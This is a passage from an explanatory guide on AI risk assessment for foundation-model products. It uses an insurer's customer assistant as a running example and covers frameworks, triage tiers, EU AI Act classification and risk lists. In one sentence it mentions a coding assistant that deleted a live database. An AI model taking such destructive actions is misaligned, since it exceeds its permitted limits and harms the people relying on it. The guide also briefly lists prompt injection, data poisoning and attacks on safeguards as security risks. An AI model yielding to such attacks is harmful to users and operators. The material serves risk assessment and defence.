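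To "measure" the risk, claims handlers would write questions about empty houses, with known answers, and test the finished product on them in conditions close to real use. They would also check that each linked clause supports the answer. NIST suggests that structured feedback exercises, such as attempts to break the system, be run by people who are not directly involved in developing it. To "manage" the risk, the insurer could mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. It could have the assistant ask whether anyone lives in the house before answering, or send all questions about empty houses to staff. Transferring the risk to the model provider is unlikely to work if the contract caps damages at a year's fees.

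ISO/IEC 42005 leads to different notes because it gives so much space to the people affected. These include the policyholder, the rest of the household, the staff who handle complaints, and a downstairs neighbour whose ceiling is also wet but who has never used the assistant. The insurer would also record benefits, such as a quick answer for someone with a burst pipe at night. It would note under foreseeable misuse that a customer may treat an explanation as a decision and send a builder a screenshot as proof that the insurer will pay.

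Listing harms to each group could also reveal the opposite error, in which the assistant says the policy excludes a loss that it covers. A customer who believes this never makes the claim, and the insurer won't hear about it because people rarely complain about claims they didn't make. A team that had started from false promises of cover could easily have kept measuring only those.

The two frameworks overlap, and a careful team could find the second error with either. NIST's "map" function also includes positive and negative impacts on individuals, but an impact assessment gives them their own pages, which makes them harder to skip. NIST's profile adds more on testing, suppliers and stopping the system. If the insurer used only ISO/IEC 42005, it might describe the harm to the household well but have no plan for when the provider changes the model.

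### Scores and pass marks

Teams using the UK toolkit score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means a probability under 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means 50–80%, and 5 means over 80%. The toolkit supplies questions in nine categories, from finance to security, and teams enter their scores in a workbook.

These bands work badly for a product with heavy traffic unless the team first decides what it is counting. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a false promise of cover, and the insurer gives that an impact of 3. Per conversation, the probability is 0.1%, so the likelihood is 1 and the risk scores 3 out of 25. But if conversations fail independently, the probability of at least one false promise in a day is

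1 − 0.999^20,000 ≈ 99.9999998%

The likelihood is now 5 and the risk scores 15, although the assistant hasn't changed. Even at one failure in 10,000 conversations, the probability of at least one failure a day is about 86%, which also scores 5. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* does not specify a period or unit for the bands, so someone could get a low score on purpose without writing anything false. The insurer should state the period and write the expected number of failures next to the score, because "almost certain" describes both two failures a day and 200.

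The toolkit's questions are more useful than its arithmetic. Several concern redress, such as whether people can contest an output and who has the authority to remedy a harm. For the insurer, these raise the question of whether it will honour a wrong answer. Others cover what happens when a third party's software fails, and whether the risk can be meaningfully passed on to that party.

Singapore's kit uses tests instead of scores. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards. A team picks the risks that matter for its product, sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests and compares the results with the pass marks.

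IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing a disappointing result. A team may change it later if it can justify doing so, for example because it has added another safeguard. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. For other harms, a team can compare the product with its previous version, with similar products or with the people who did the work before. The insurer probably doesn't know how often its call-centre staff give wrong answers about cover, so it would have to ask them the same questions to compare them with the product.

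A pass mark that suits one product can be dangerous for another. IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies that by default requires safe responses to 95% of its prompts. Those prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, which most real users never try to do. If the insurer allowed failures in 5% of its ordinary conversations, it would accept 1,000 bad ones a day. The same caution applies to the overall A-to-E ratings in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, which describes software for running an earlier version of the kit.

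### What the frameworks leave open on depth and timing

**Depth.** NIST lists factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, including possible malicious use, dependence on other IT systems and how much performance varies over time. It does not set the number of tiers or the work each requires. It also recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risks, which leaves the organisation to decide what is proportionate.

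The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 describes a short assessment that determines whether a system needs a full one. ISO/IEC leaves the definition of "high-risk" for this purpose to the organisation, which must document it. IMDA describes deeper testing more concretely, as covering more topics and kinds of question, finer variations of each question, and repeated runs with the worst result reported alongside the average. How much testing is enough depends on the stakes, but a team that can't do all this can run everything once and repeat only the prompts with borderline results.

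**Timing.** NIST's framework includes periodic review but lets the organisation decide how often. A separate NIST document, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after launch. The UK toolkit recommends reassessing risks "as required", for example when the underlying model is updated or after a trial release. The Singapore kit concentrates on tests before launch.

ISO/IEC goes furthest by listing changes that should make an organisation consider reassessment. These include changes in the system's use, users, data and performance, and in the law and the organisation's contracts. The draft recommends finishing the new assessment before making the change. The insurer can do this when it rewrites its own system prompt, but not when the provider alters the model without notice.

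Leaving so much open is reasonable because the harm from an error depends on how the product is used, so no single number of test questions would suit every product. But two insurers could both truthfully say they follow NIST even if one asks its assistant 50 questions once a year and the other asks 5,000 every month. Anyone judging an assessment should therefore check the number of tests and the date of the last one before looking at the name of the framework.

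### The objection that frameworks produce paperwork

A company can complete all of these documents without making its product any safer. Suppose a row in the insurer's workbook reads "Inaccurate answers. Likelihood 2, impact 3. Mitigation: human oversight. Owner: product team." The row is complete and the score is low, but nobody has tested the assistant by asking it questions, and the human oversight consists of staff who read a small fraction of the conversations. The company could have used the time it spent on the form for testing.

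Two of the frameworks' publishers give the objection some support. NIST describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature, so a well-kept record may rest on weak measurements. IMDA warns that assurance claims lack credibility without well-designed tests.

A proper test of the objection would compare harm at similar companies with and without a framework, for example by counting the customers who lose money through a wrong answer. Even then, a difference could arise because companies that adopt a framework were more careful from the start. Counting policies, completed forms or certificates would not settle the question, because the objection is that these have little value.

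The usual defence is that a shared process makes gaps visible. An empty "owner" field shows that nobody is responsible, and a regulator or a new employee can spot it without understanding the model. NIST recommends that organisations document the risks they cannot measure and explain why. If the insurer followed that advice, it would have to record that it does not know how many customers abandon valid claims, and a manager could then decide whether to pay for a survey.

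IMDA gives an example of a process that changed what a company did. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did not know where to begin with AI risks. It listed how people would use the product and what could go wrong in each case, then settled on three risks: wrong figures, attempts to manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of customers' data. It planned its tests and safeguards around them. This success story comes from the organisation that advised CREX, and it describes better-directed testing rather than fewer wrong figures.

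The defence is convincing only where filling a gap leads to action. The objection is strongest against scores and certificates, which can look the same whether or not anyone has tested the product. It is weaker against a contract clause that requires notice of changes, or a set of questions the assistant must answer correctly before launch. A builder can apply the same distinction to its own files by treating each risk as unfinished until it leads to a test result, a change in the product or a signed decision to accept the risk.

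### Choosing one framework and borrowing from the others

A builder should start with the framework that someone outside the company will hold it to. If a large customer demands a certificate, that framework is ISO/IEC 42001. A UK government department should start with the UK toolkit. A US bank should start with what its supervisors use, such as OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers vendor risk and risk tiers.

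If nobody outside demands anything, NIST's framework with AI 600-1 is the best starting point for most builders. It is free, while ISO and IEC charge for their standards, and it deals directly with models from a supplier. The builder can then borrow what NIST leaves thin:

- from ISO/IEC 42005, the description of everyone affected and the list of changes that may call for a new assessment
- from Singapore's kit, the test methods and the habit of setting pass marks first
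- from the UK toolkit, the questions about redress and third-party failures

A company should not run two complete frameworks side by side. The same risk would then appear in two registers with two scores, and sooner or later someone would update only one of them. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* allows teams to use an existing risk register instead of its workbook, as long as they can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners. This is sensible for private companies too.

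The insurer would organise the work on its assistant under NIST's four functions, add a few pages on the people affected, and attach the test questions and results. It would keep all of this in its existing risk register. None of the frameworks specifies how many questions to ask or when to ask them again, so the insurer has to write those two rules itself. Following a framework also does not mean that it has met its legal duties.

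## Deciding how deep an assessment should go

Suppose the insurer has 40 products built on foundation models, most of them small tools for its own staff. If a thorough assessment takes 80 days of work, assessing every product that way would take 3,200 days, or a year's work for about 15 people. If the insurer spent two days on each product instead, a tool that ranks job applicants would get as little time as one that tidies up meeting notes.

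Most organisations therefore need triage, a short screening that assigns each product a light, standard or full assessment. Before the team builds a product, someone spends what should be an hour or two answering the same few questions about it. If 30 of the insurer's products need light assessments of two days each, eight need standard ones of 30 days and two need full ones of 80 days, the total falls to 460 days, or about a year's work for two people. All the insurer's figures in this section are illustrative.

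### Five factors and why they matter

| Factor | Light | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | An annoyance that someone can correct | A loss that the company can make good | Harm to health, livelihood or rights, or harm that nobody can undo |
| People affected | Trained staff | Customers or the public | People who are vulnerable or have no real choice, or more people than the company could compensate |
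| Autonomy and tools | Writes text for the person who asked | Answers outsiders directly or looks up their data | Pays, deletes or refuses something without anyone's approval |
| Checking before the output takes effect | Someone competent reads every output | The recipient can check but may not | Nobody is likely to check in time |
| Novelty | Close to a product the company already runs | New to the company | Novelty alone never leads here |

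A product goes into the highest tier that any of its answers points to.

Whether a harm can be reversed matters separately from its size. The insurer can pay a customer €2,000 after a wrong answer about cover, but it cannot give a rejected applicant the job once someone else has it. The number of people matters because more use leads to more failures. At one failure in 1,000 uses, a tool that staff use 20 times a day fails about once every 50 days, while the customer assistant, used 20,000 times a day, fails 20 times a day on average. Failures also do more harm to vulnerable people. For example, a wrong answer about cover is much worse for a customer with no savings.

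A mistake in a product that only writes text does damage only if a person acts on it, whereas a product with tools can do damage directly, as the coding assistant that deleted a live database did. Whether a person can catch the mistake first depends on how long checking takes. A marketing manager can judge a slogan in seconds, but checking a summary of a 60-page policy may take as long as reading the policy, so people will often skip it. The screening should count human review as a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time, the knowledge and the original document.

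A company knows less about how a new product can fail because it lacks the complaints and test results it has for a familiar one. A new product therefore deserves a closer look, but being new does not make a harmless tool dangerous, so novelty alone justifies no more than a standard assessment.

### Materiality in US bank guidance

US bank supervisors sort models by a simpler test, which they call materiality. The test appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative AI, so a builder that applies the test to a generative AI product is only borrowing the idea.

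Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for and how important that use is, which the bank has to judge. A model that ranks high on either warrants more rigorous oversight. If a model is immaterial, the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

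The depth of an assessment must also depend on the product's purpose. The insurer's applicant-ranking tool handles 3,000 applicants a year, while the customer assistant has that many conversations in under four hours. Ranking products by volume alone would put the applicant-ranking tool near the bottom.

The Federal Reserve treats a model's inherent risk, which depends on factors such as its complexity, assumptions and input quality, separately from its exposure and purpose. When a company builds all its products on one foundation model, much of that inherent risk is the same for each product, so the depth of each assessment should depend mostly on the product's exposure and purpose.

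Builders need to adapt this idea because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. An insurer may never notice a loss from wrongly rejecting a good applicant, so it should consider how much the output matters to the applicant as well as to the business.

### When the law sets the depth

Some products need a deep assessment whatever the company's own screening shows. The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a product that needs a third-party check under EU safety laws, such as those for medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It also classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Only the listed uses within those areas count, so a system does not become high-risk just because a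 personnel department uses it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how to apply these rules. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines, and even the final version will not be binding. A builder should check for a newer version, but the draft is still a good guide to how the authorities are likely to read the Act.

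The European Commission says that having a person make the final decision does not keep a product out of the high-risk category, though many companies assume it does. Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot exempt a system from the category.

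There is a narrow exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that fall under a listed use but do not materially influence the decision. The system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
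- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption has to write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database.

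The Commission's examples, including those on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, show how small the difference can be.

| High-risk | Exempt or outside the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for recruiters, who can override the ranking | Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search |
| Choosing which social media users see a job advert by evaluating their characteristics | Advertising the company as a good employer, with no particular job |
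| Answering an official's legal questions about one person's claim to care benefits | Telling the official facts from the file, such as the person's age |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | Doing the same for home insurance |

Claims handling shows why a company should not use the legal list as its whole triage. A tool that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the listed insurance use, although the European Commission accepts that the outcome of that check might affect how people benefit from their insurance. A wrongly refused claim for an operation could do more harm than a slightly wrong premium. Such a tool would go to the full tier under the insurer's own triage questions, and the insurer should follow that result rather than the legal list.

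Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the article, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance.

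The deployer has to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they could suffer. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. A city council that used AI to rank applicants would have to do this assessment. A private insurer that used the same tool would not, unless it also provided public services, but it would have to do one if it used AI to price life insurance. This duty applies from December 2027, like the others for Annex III systems.

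**The data protection impact assessment.** Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and covers far more products. According to the compliance blog CyberWerkSuite, the assessment is required when processing personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For all three of the insurer's products, that is the insurer, even if the data passes through the model provider's servers. If a deployer must do both assessments, Article 27 lets it refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

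The insurer can turn these rules into minimum tiers. A high-risk system always gets a full assessment, and a product that needs a data protection impact assessment gets at least a standard assessment.

### What each tier contains

No law or framework sets the size of the tiers, so the numbers below are illustrative. A company should replace them with its own after it has timed a few assessments.

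| | Light | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The product's owner and one colleague from another team | The product team, a subject expert, and legal, data protection and security staff | The same people, an independent reviewer and some of the people affected |
| Work | 2 days | 30 days | 80 days |
| Tests | 50 typical requests, with every answer read by a person | 3,000 questions with known answers, and attempts to break the product | The standard tests, comparisons between groups of people, and tests by outsiders |
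| Record | One page | Risks, test results and any data protection assessment | The same, plus the documents that the law requires |
| Sign-off | The manager who owns the product | A named executive | A named executive, after a written opinion from the reviewer |

Most of the work in a standard assessment is reading answers. At three minutes each, 3,000 answers take 150 hours, or 20 working days. The number of questions needed depends on how rare a failure the company wants to detect, so a product with milder failures could need far fewer.

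The one-page light assessment should name the model and state what would move the product to a higher tier, such as giving customers access to it. This follows the bank supervisors' approach to immaterial models. Without that statement, a small tool can gradually become an important one that nobody has assessed.

The Federal Reserve's "effective challenge" is a useful standard for the independent reviewer in a full assessment. It requires people with the expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A small company may have nobody with all three. It can hire a consultant for the expertise and independence, but an executive then has to promise in advance that the consultant's objections can stop the launch.

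Eighty days may be too few for a company building its first high-risk system. Companies can normally show that they meet the Act's requirements by following harmonised standards, but these are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

### Three of the insurer's products

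The drafting aid helps 400 employees write letters, slogans and internal notes. The customer assistant explains home insurance. The ranking tool reads CVs and lists applicants for recruiters in order of suitability.

| | Drafting aid | Customer assistant | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Light: a clumsy letter | Standard: a repair bill that the insurer can repay | Full: a lost job |
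| People affected | Light: trained staff | Standard: customers | Full: applicants, who cannot avoid the tool |
| Autonomy and tools | Light: writes drafts | Standard: answers customers and looks up their policies | Light: produces a list |
| Checking | Light: the author reads each draft | Standard: the customer can open the clause | Full: nobody reads most of the CVs ranked low |
| Novelty | Light: replaces a similar tool | Standard: new to the insurer | Standard: new to the insurer |
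| Legal minimum | None, if its purpose stays narrow | Standard: probably needs a data protection assessment | Full: a high-risk use |
| **Tier** | **Light** | **Standard** | **Full** |

The drafting aid is the easiest to classify, but its classification could change depending on how the insurer describes it. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An insurer that announces "one writing assistant for every task in every department" could therefore be putting a high-risk system into service. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of use is not enough if the training video shows a manager comparing CVs. The instructions, the training and the announcement all have to describe the same limited purpose.

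The customer assistant falls outside the high-risk insurance use because home insurance is not on the list. The harder case is when it wrongly tells a customer that a loss isn't covered, because the customer may then never make a claim and the insurer cannot compensate them. On a strict reading, nobody can undo that harm, so the whole assistant belongs in the full tier.

The insurer could do the full assessment, or it could change the design. Whenever the assistant says that a loss doesn't seem to be covered, it could add that the customer can still submit a claim and that a person will decide. Most of these mistakes would then be caught in time, and a standard assessment would be reasonable. But the insurer would have to test that the message appears every time and that customers understand it, because the case for a standard assessment depends on both.

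The ranking tool can determine which applicants are considered, even though recruiters can ignore its ranking. If 300 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the other 280 applicants lose their chance without anyone reading theirs. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which recruiters can review and override the rankings, and classifies the system as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply, since the tool evaluates each applicant and almost certainly profiles them.

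### Adding up unlike things

Many companies score each factor from 1 to 5 and add the scores, which looks more precise than a table of descriptions. Here is how that could work for the ranking tool and a chatbot that tells customers the insurer's branch hours.

| | Ranking tool | Opening-hours chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | 5 | 1 |
| People affected | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomy and tools | 1 | 3 |
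| Checking | 2 | 2 |
| Novelty | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **14** |

Each score is defensible on its own. The ranking tool affects few people, only produces a list for recruiters to check, and resembles products that other companies sell. Yet the chatbot's total would give it a deeper assessment than the ranking tool, which can keep someone from getting a job, because the chatbot's higher scores for people affected, autonomy and novelty together outweigh its much lower score for severity.

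Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) note in *AI Risk Profiles* that counting the risks that apply to a system gives them all equal weight, so a remote possibility can count as much as a likely harm, such as a model bringing racial stereotypes into employment decisions. They argue that weighted scores don't solve this because, without data on actual harm, the weights reflect the opinions of whoever chose them. They used a plain summary of risks and safeguards instead, but hoped that someone would develop a scoring method that makes its subjective weights visible.

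Letting the highest answer decide the tier prevents a low score from cancelling a high one, but one overcautious answer can add 78 days. That is usually better than assessing a product too lightly. If half of a company's products end up in the full tier, though, its descriptions are too strict and the reviewers will soon start to rush.

### Descriptions written to fit a tier

A team that can save 78 days by describing its product differently will be tempted to do so, perhaps without realising it. It might call the ranking tool "a system that supports recruiters". Or it might split the tool into three programs that extract skills from CVs, compare them with the job description and sort the results, and then describe each program as clerical.

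EU law gives some protection against this. The European Commission would assess the three programs as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. Authorities can also fine a provider that has misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But they will examine few products, and these protections don't cover products well outside the high-risk category, so the company needs its own checks.

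The most useful safeguard is to have someone outside the product team choose the tier, after watching the product work. That person should look at the system prompt, the list of tools and their permissions, and whatever the team has told its users. A product that can issue refunds belongs in the full tier even if the team calls it an "information service" on its form. Once the product is running, a sample of real requests will show whether people use it as described. If an insurer rechecks six of its 30 light-tier products and has to move two of them to a higher tier, it should recheck the other 24 as well.

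Stricter checks can also backfire. If registering a small tool means weeks of argument, employees will build it without registering it, and it will get no assessment. This is a good reason to limit light-tier assessments to two days, even though some will miss risks.

### Small products that fail together

Triage covers one product at a time, so it can miss what products have in common. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing model risk in aggregate as well, including anything that could affect several models at once, such as shared data or methods.

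Suppose each of the insurer's 30 light products has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more products fail on the same day is about one in four trillion. If every fault comes from the model they share, all 30 fail together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year. Both cases average 0.3 failures a day, and the 30 individual assessments are the same in both.

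Real products fall in between, because some faults come from the model and others from a product's own prompt or documents. Faults in the shared model can also weaken the insurer's safeguards. If a model outage stops the customer assistant, the staff who take over its conversations may depend on the drafting aid, which has stopped too. And if the insurer uses the same model to check the assistant's answers, the checker may misread an exclusion the same way the assistant did and approve the mistake.

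The insurer should therefore keep a list of which products use which model and version, and triage each group that shares a model as if it were a single product. The main questions for the group are how much work would stop if every product in it failed at once, and whether anyone could do that work by hand. Thirty products that each need only a light assessment can easily justify a standard assessment of the model they share. The insurer has to do that assessment only once, and each product can then use the results.

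## Identifying what can go wrong in one product

The insurer's triage gave the customer assistant a standard assessment of 30 days. The team should spend the first few of those days listing what could go wrong, because nobody writes a test for a failure they haven't thought of. The work goes in this order:

1. Describe the use, including misuse that the team can foresee.
2. List everyone the product could affect, including people who never use it.
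3. Trace each failure from its cause to the harm.
4. Record the safeguards that already exist.
5. Estimate how severe the harm is and how often it happens.
6. Name one person who owns the risk.

The results go into a risk register, a table with one row for each risk.

### From a description to a chain of events

A good description fits on a page and covers who asks what, what the model receives, and what people do with the answer. "A chatbot for policy questions" would be too short for the insurer because it leaves out the tool that looks up a customer's policy and the team's plan to let customers attach documents such as a plumber's report.

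Much foreseeable misuse is innocent. A customer with water coming through the ceiling may consult the assistant instead of turning off the water. Claims handlers may start using the assistant to decide claims because that is quicker than reading the policy. Other misuse is deliberate, as when a customer asks how to describe an old stain so that the insurer pays for a new carpet.

The questionnaire by Piorkowski and colleagues has one question about a model's users and another about people its output may affect "even if they never interact with the model themselves". The second question could lead the insurer to consider couples who have separated but still share a policy. One partner might ask the assistant which address it has on file and receive the other's new address.

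Tracing a failure means writing down each event between the cause and the harm. Suppose the search finds the clause on water damage but misses the exclusion for empty houses. The assistant says the loss is covered, the customer orders repairs, and the insurer refuses the claim. At the rates assumed earlier (a mistake in one conversation in 1,000, and one in a hundred of those customers spending €2,000), this costs customers €146,000 a year. Listing the events shows where to intervene, which a row that reads only "hallucination" does not. The product team can improve the search or have the assistant advise customers to wait for a decision before ordering repairs, and the insurer can pay the claim anyway.

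Similar harms can need different safeguards, depending on their cause. Natanzi and Tang point out that private data can leak from a model's weights, retrieved documents, logs or tools, and that stopping a model from memorising its training data does not prevent a search from returning too much. In the case of the separated couple, the insurer's filter blocks replies containing another customer's details, but it may let the address through because they share a policy.

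For each safeguard, the team should record whether anyone has tested it. The assistant links to the relevant clause, for example, but the link prevents few losses if hardly anyone opens it. Each risk's owner should be someone who can change the product or stop it. The insurer should therefore assign the risk from attached documents to someone who can switch attachments off.

### Using published lists to find gaps

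The team should write its own list of risks first and then check it against a published one, since starting from a general list tends to produce entries that aren't specific to the product. NIST's twelve risks are enough for a quick check. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

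The repository sorts its risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). At five minutes each, the team could go through the subdomains in two hours, whereas going through the 1,725 individual risks would take 144 hours. Much of that longer time would go on repeats, because the repository keeps equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". For each subdomain, the team should either write a row specific to the product or note briefly why the subdomain doesn't apply.

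Perhaps eight of the 24 subdomains would yield a specific risk for the insurer. "Unequal performance across groups" could become "answers are less accurate for customers who write in a second language". "AI welfare and rights" would drop out. If a subdomain looks important but vague, the team can read the individual entries under it. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring these entries alongside real incidents and governance documents.

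For security, a shorter list is available from OWASP (2026), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its order:

1. prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behaviour in ways the builder did not intend
2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
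4. supply chain risks
5. poisoning of data or models
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context
9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which search software stores text
10. improper handling of outputs

The insurer's team might well have missed the sixth risk. If someone's script started a million conversations at one cent each, the insurer would owe its model provider €10,000. But the list would not lead the team to consider distressed customers, because it covers security risks.

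The team should not copy the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if practitioners had overrated the risk. Either way, an industry-wide ranking is weak evidence about one assistant that will read documents written by strangers.

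Lists also reflect the concerns of whoever wrote them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers described on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with those in an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 real incidents.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
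| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Both groups paid less attention to malicious use and misinformation than the incidents justify. The incidents come from news reports, though, and a deepfake scam is more likely to make the news than a wrong answer about home insurance. The percentages are therefore a reason to look at incidents as well as lists, but the insurer can't use them as probabilities for its own product. Documentation from model developers may not help much either. Of the 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, 52,983 contained only the unfilled template.

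### Questionnaires that start from the use

Sherman and Eisenberg observed in 2024 that finding the risks of a particular product relied on expertise and left considerable room for subjectivity. Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, tried to make the process more systematic. They set four requirements for a risk identification framework:

- It considers every part of the system, including the data, the model, the prompt and the context.
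- The use determines which risks matter.
- It links each risk to the parts that cause it and to the stage at which someone can identify it.
- People with little knowledge of AI risks can understand it.

They then chose five risks and asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, when each risk might apply. The panel came up with 14 conditions, which the authors turned into questions. The project owner answers the first questionnaire when defining the use, and a data scientist answers the second when the organisation acquires a model. The third, answered when the team puts the model to use, checks that the model's terms allow that use.

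Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. They flag prompt injection as a potential risk because members of the public, who may be malicious, can type into the assistant and see the results. They would also flag toxic output if the model's documentation didn't mention screening for it. This rule makes sense for a builder that rents its model, because otherwise a provider that disclosed less would appear safer.

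Someone still has to review the potential risks and decide which ones matter. The paper illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it finds more risks than a team would find without it. It also leaves out risks that don't come from a part of the system, such as effects on jobs. The insurer can still use the idea of asking each question as soon as somebody knows the answer.

### LITMUS and its score of 0.91

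*LITMUS*, a later IBM project (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), automates part of this. (It is unrelated to the Singapore government's testing service of the same name.) LITMUS takes a description of a use and a risk from the MIT list and combines them into a claim, such as "false or misleading information is a risk in an assistant that explains home insurance". It uses a language model to break that claim into smaller claims about parts of the use, then searches the web for evidence on each one and estimates the probability that the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS marks the risk as relevant.

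The result is a risk card with the description, the relevant risks and the sources. Tirupathi and colleagues also say that LITMUS produces a tailored dataset. The dataset appears from their description to contain retrieved passages and verdicts, so a builder would still have to write test questions.

They tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. For 200 of them, a language model had rewritten real incidents as descriptions of systems in which nothing had gone wrong yet. ChatGPT wrote the other 120 as examples where the risk did not apply. The F1 score combines the risks that a system misses with its false alarms:

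F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

LITMUS had 196 hits, 33 false alarms and four misses, which gives a score of 392/429, or 0.91. The researchers also reversed the claim to "is not a risk" and ran the same pairs through GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, without the search for evidence. The last row below shows the score of a program that calls everything a risk.

| System and wording | Misses out of 200 | False alarms out of 120 | F1 |
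|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 | 0.92 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 | 0.87 |
| Always "risk" | 0 | 120 | 0.77 |

The score shows that LITMUS can usually distinguish a documented risk from one that ChatGPT considered irrelevant. With the ordinary wording, it did no better than the language model alone. Reversing the claim raised LITMUS's misses from four to 23, although its F1 score stayed the same and Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the wording doesn't affect it. The increase is serious for a risk assessment because a person can delete a false alarm in seconds but may never notice a missing risk.

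LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. It links to pages it has found, whereas only a third of the 75 GPT-OSS-120B citations that the researchers checked had the title of a real paper. The pages LITMUS finds can still be poor evidence, though. An example card lists toxic content as a risk for software that analyses vehicle fleets because AI training data often contains toxic text, a reason that would apply to almost any product built on a language model.

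The score also doesn't show that LITMUS can produce a complete list of risks for a new product. In every test, someone had already supplied the risk, and the 200 real risks came from incidents that had made the news. The researchers acknowledge that LITMUS will miss undocumented risks because it treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. The evidence it finds can also mislead it. Given a description of Zillow's software for predicting house prices, it found papers about accurate prediction models and rejected the risk of poor performance, even though Zillow had closed its home-buying division because of inaccurate predictions.

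LITMUS doesn't estimate likelihood or severity either. For the insurer, it might confirm that false information is a risk, but the team already knew that, and the category is too broad to lead anyone to the exclusion for empty houses.

### AI-generated risk lists compared with experts' work

Most comparisons of language models with experts cover one part of the job. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested a language model on STPA, an established method for analysing hazards. It compared the model's links between hazards and losses with the handbook's own, for 75 pairs from the STPA handbook. The model found some valid links that the experts had missed, but it also produced many false ones.

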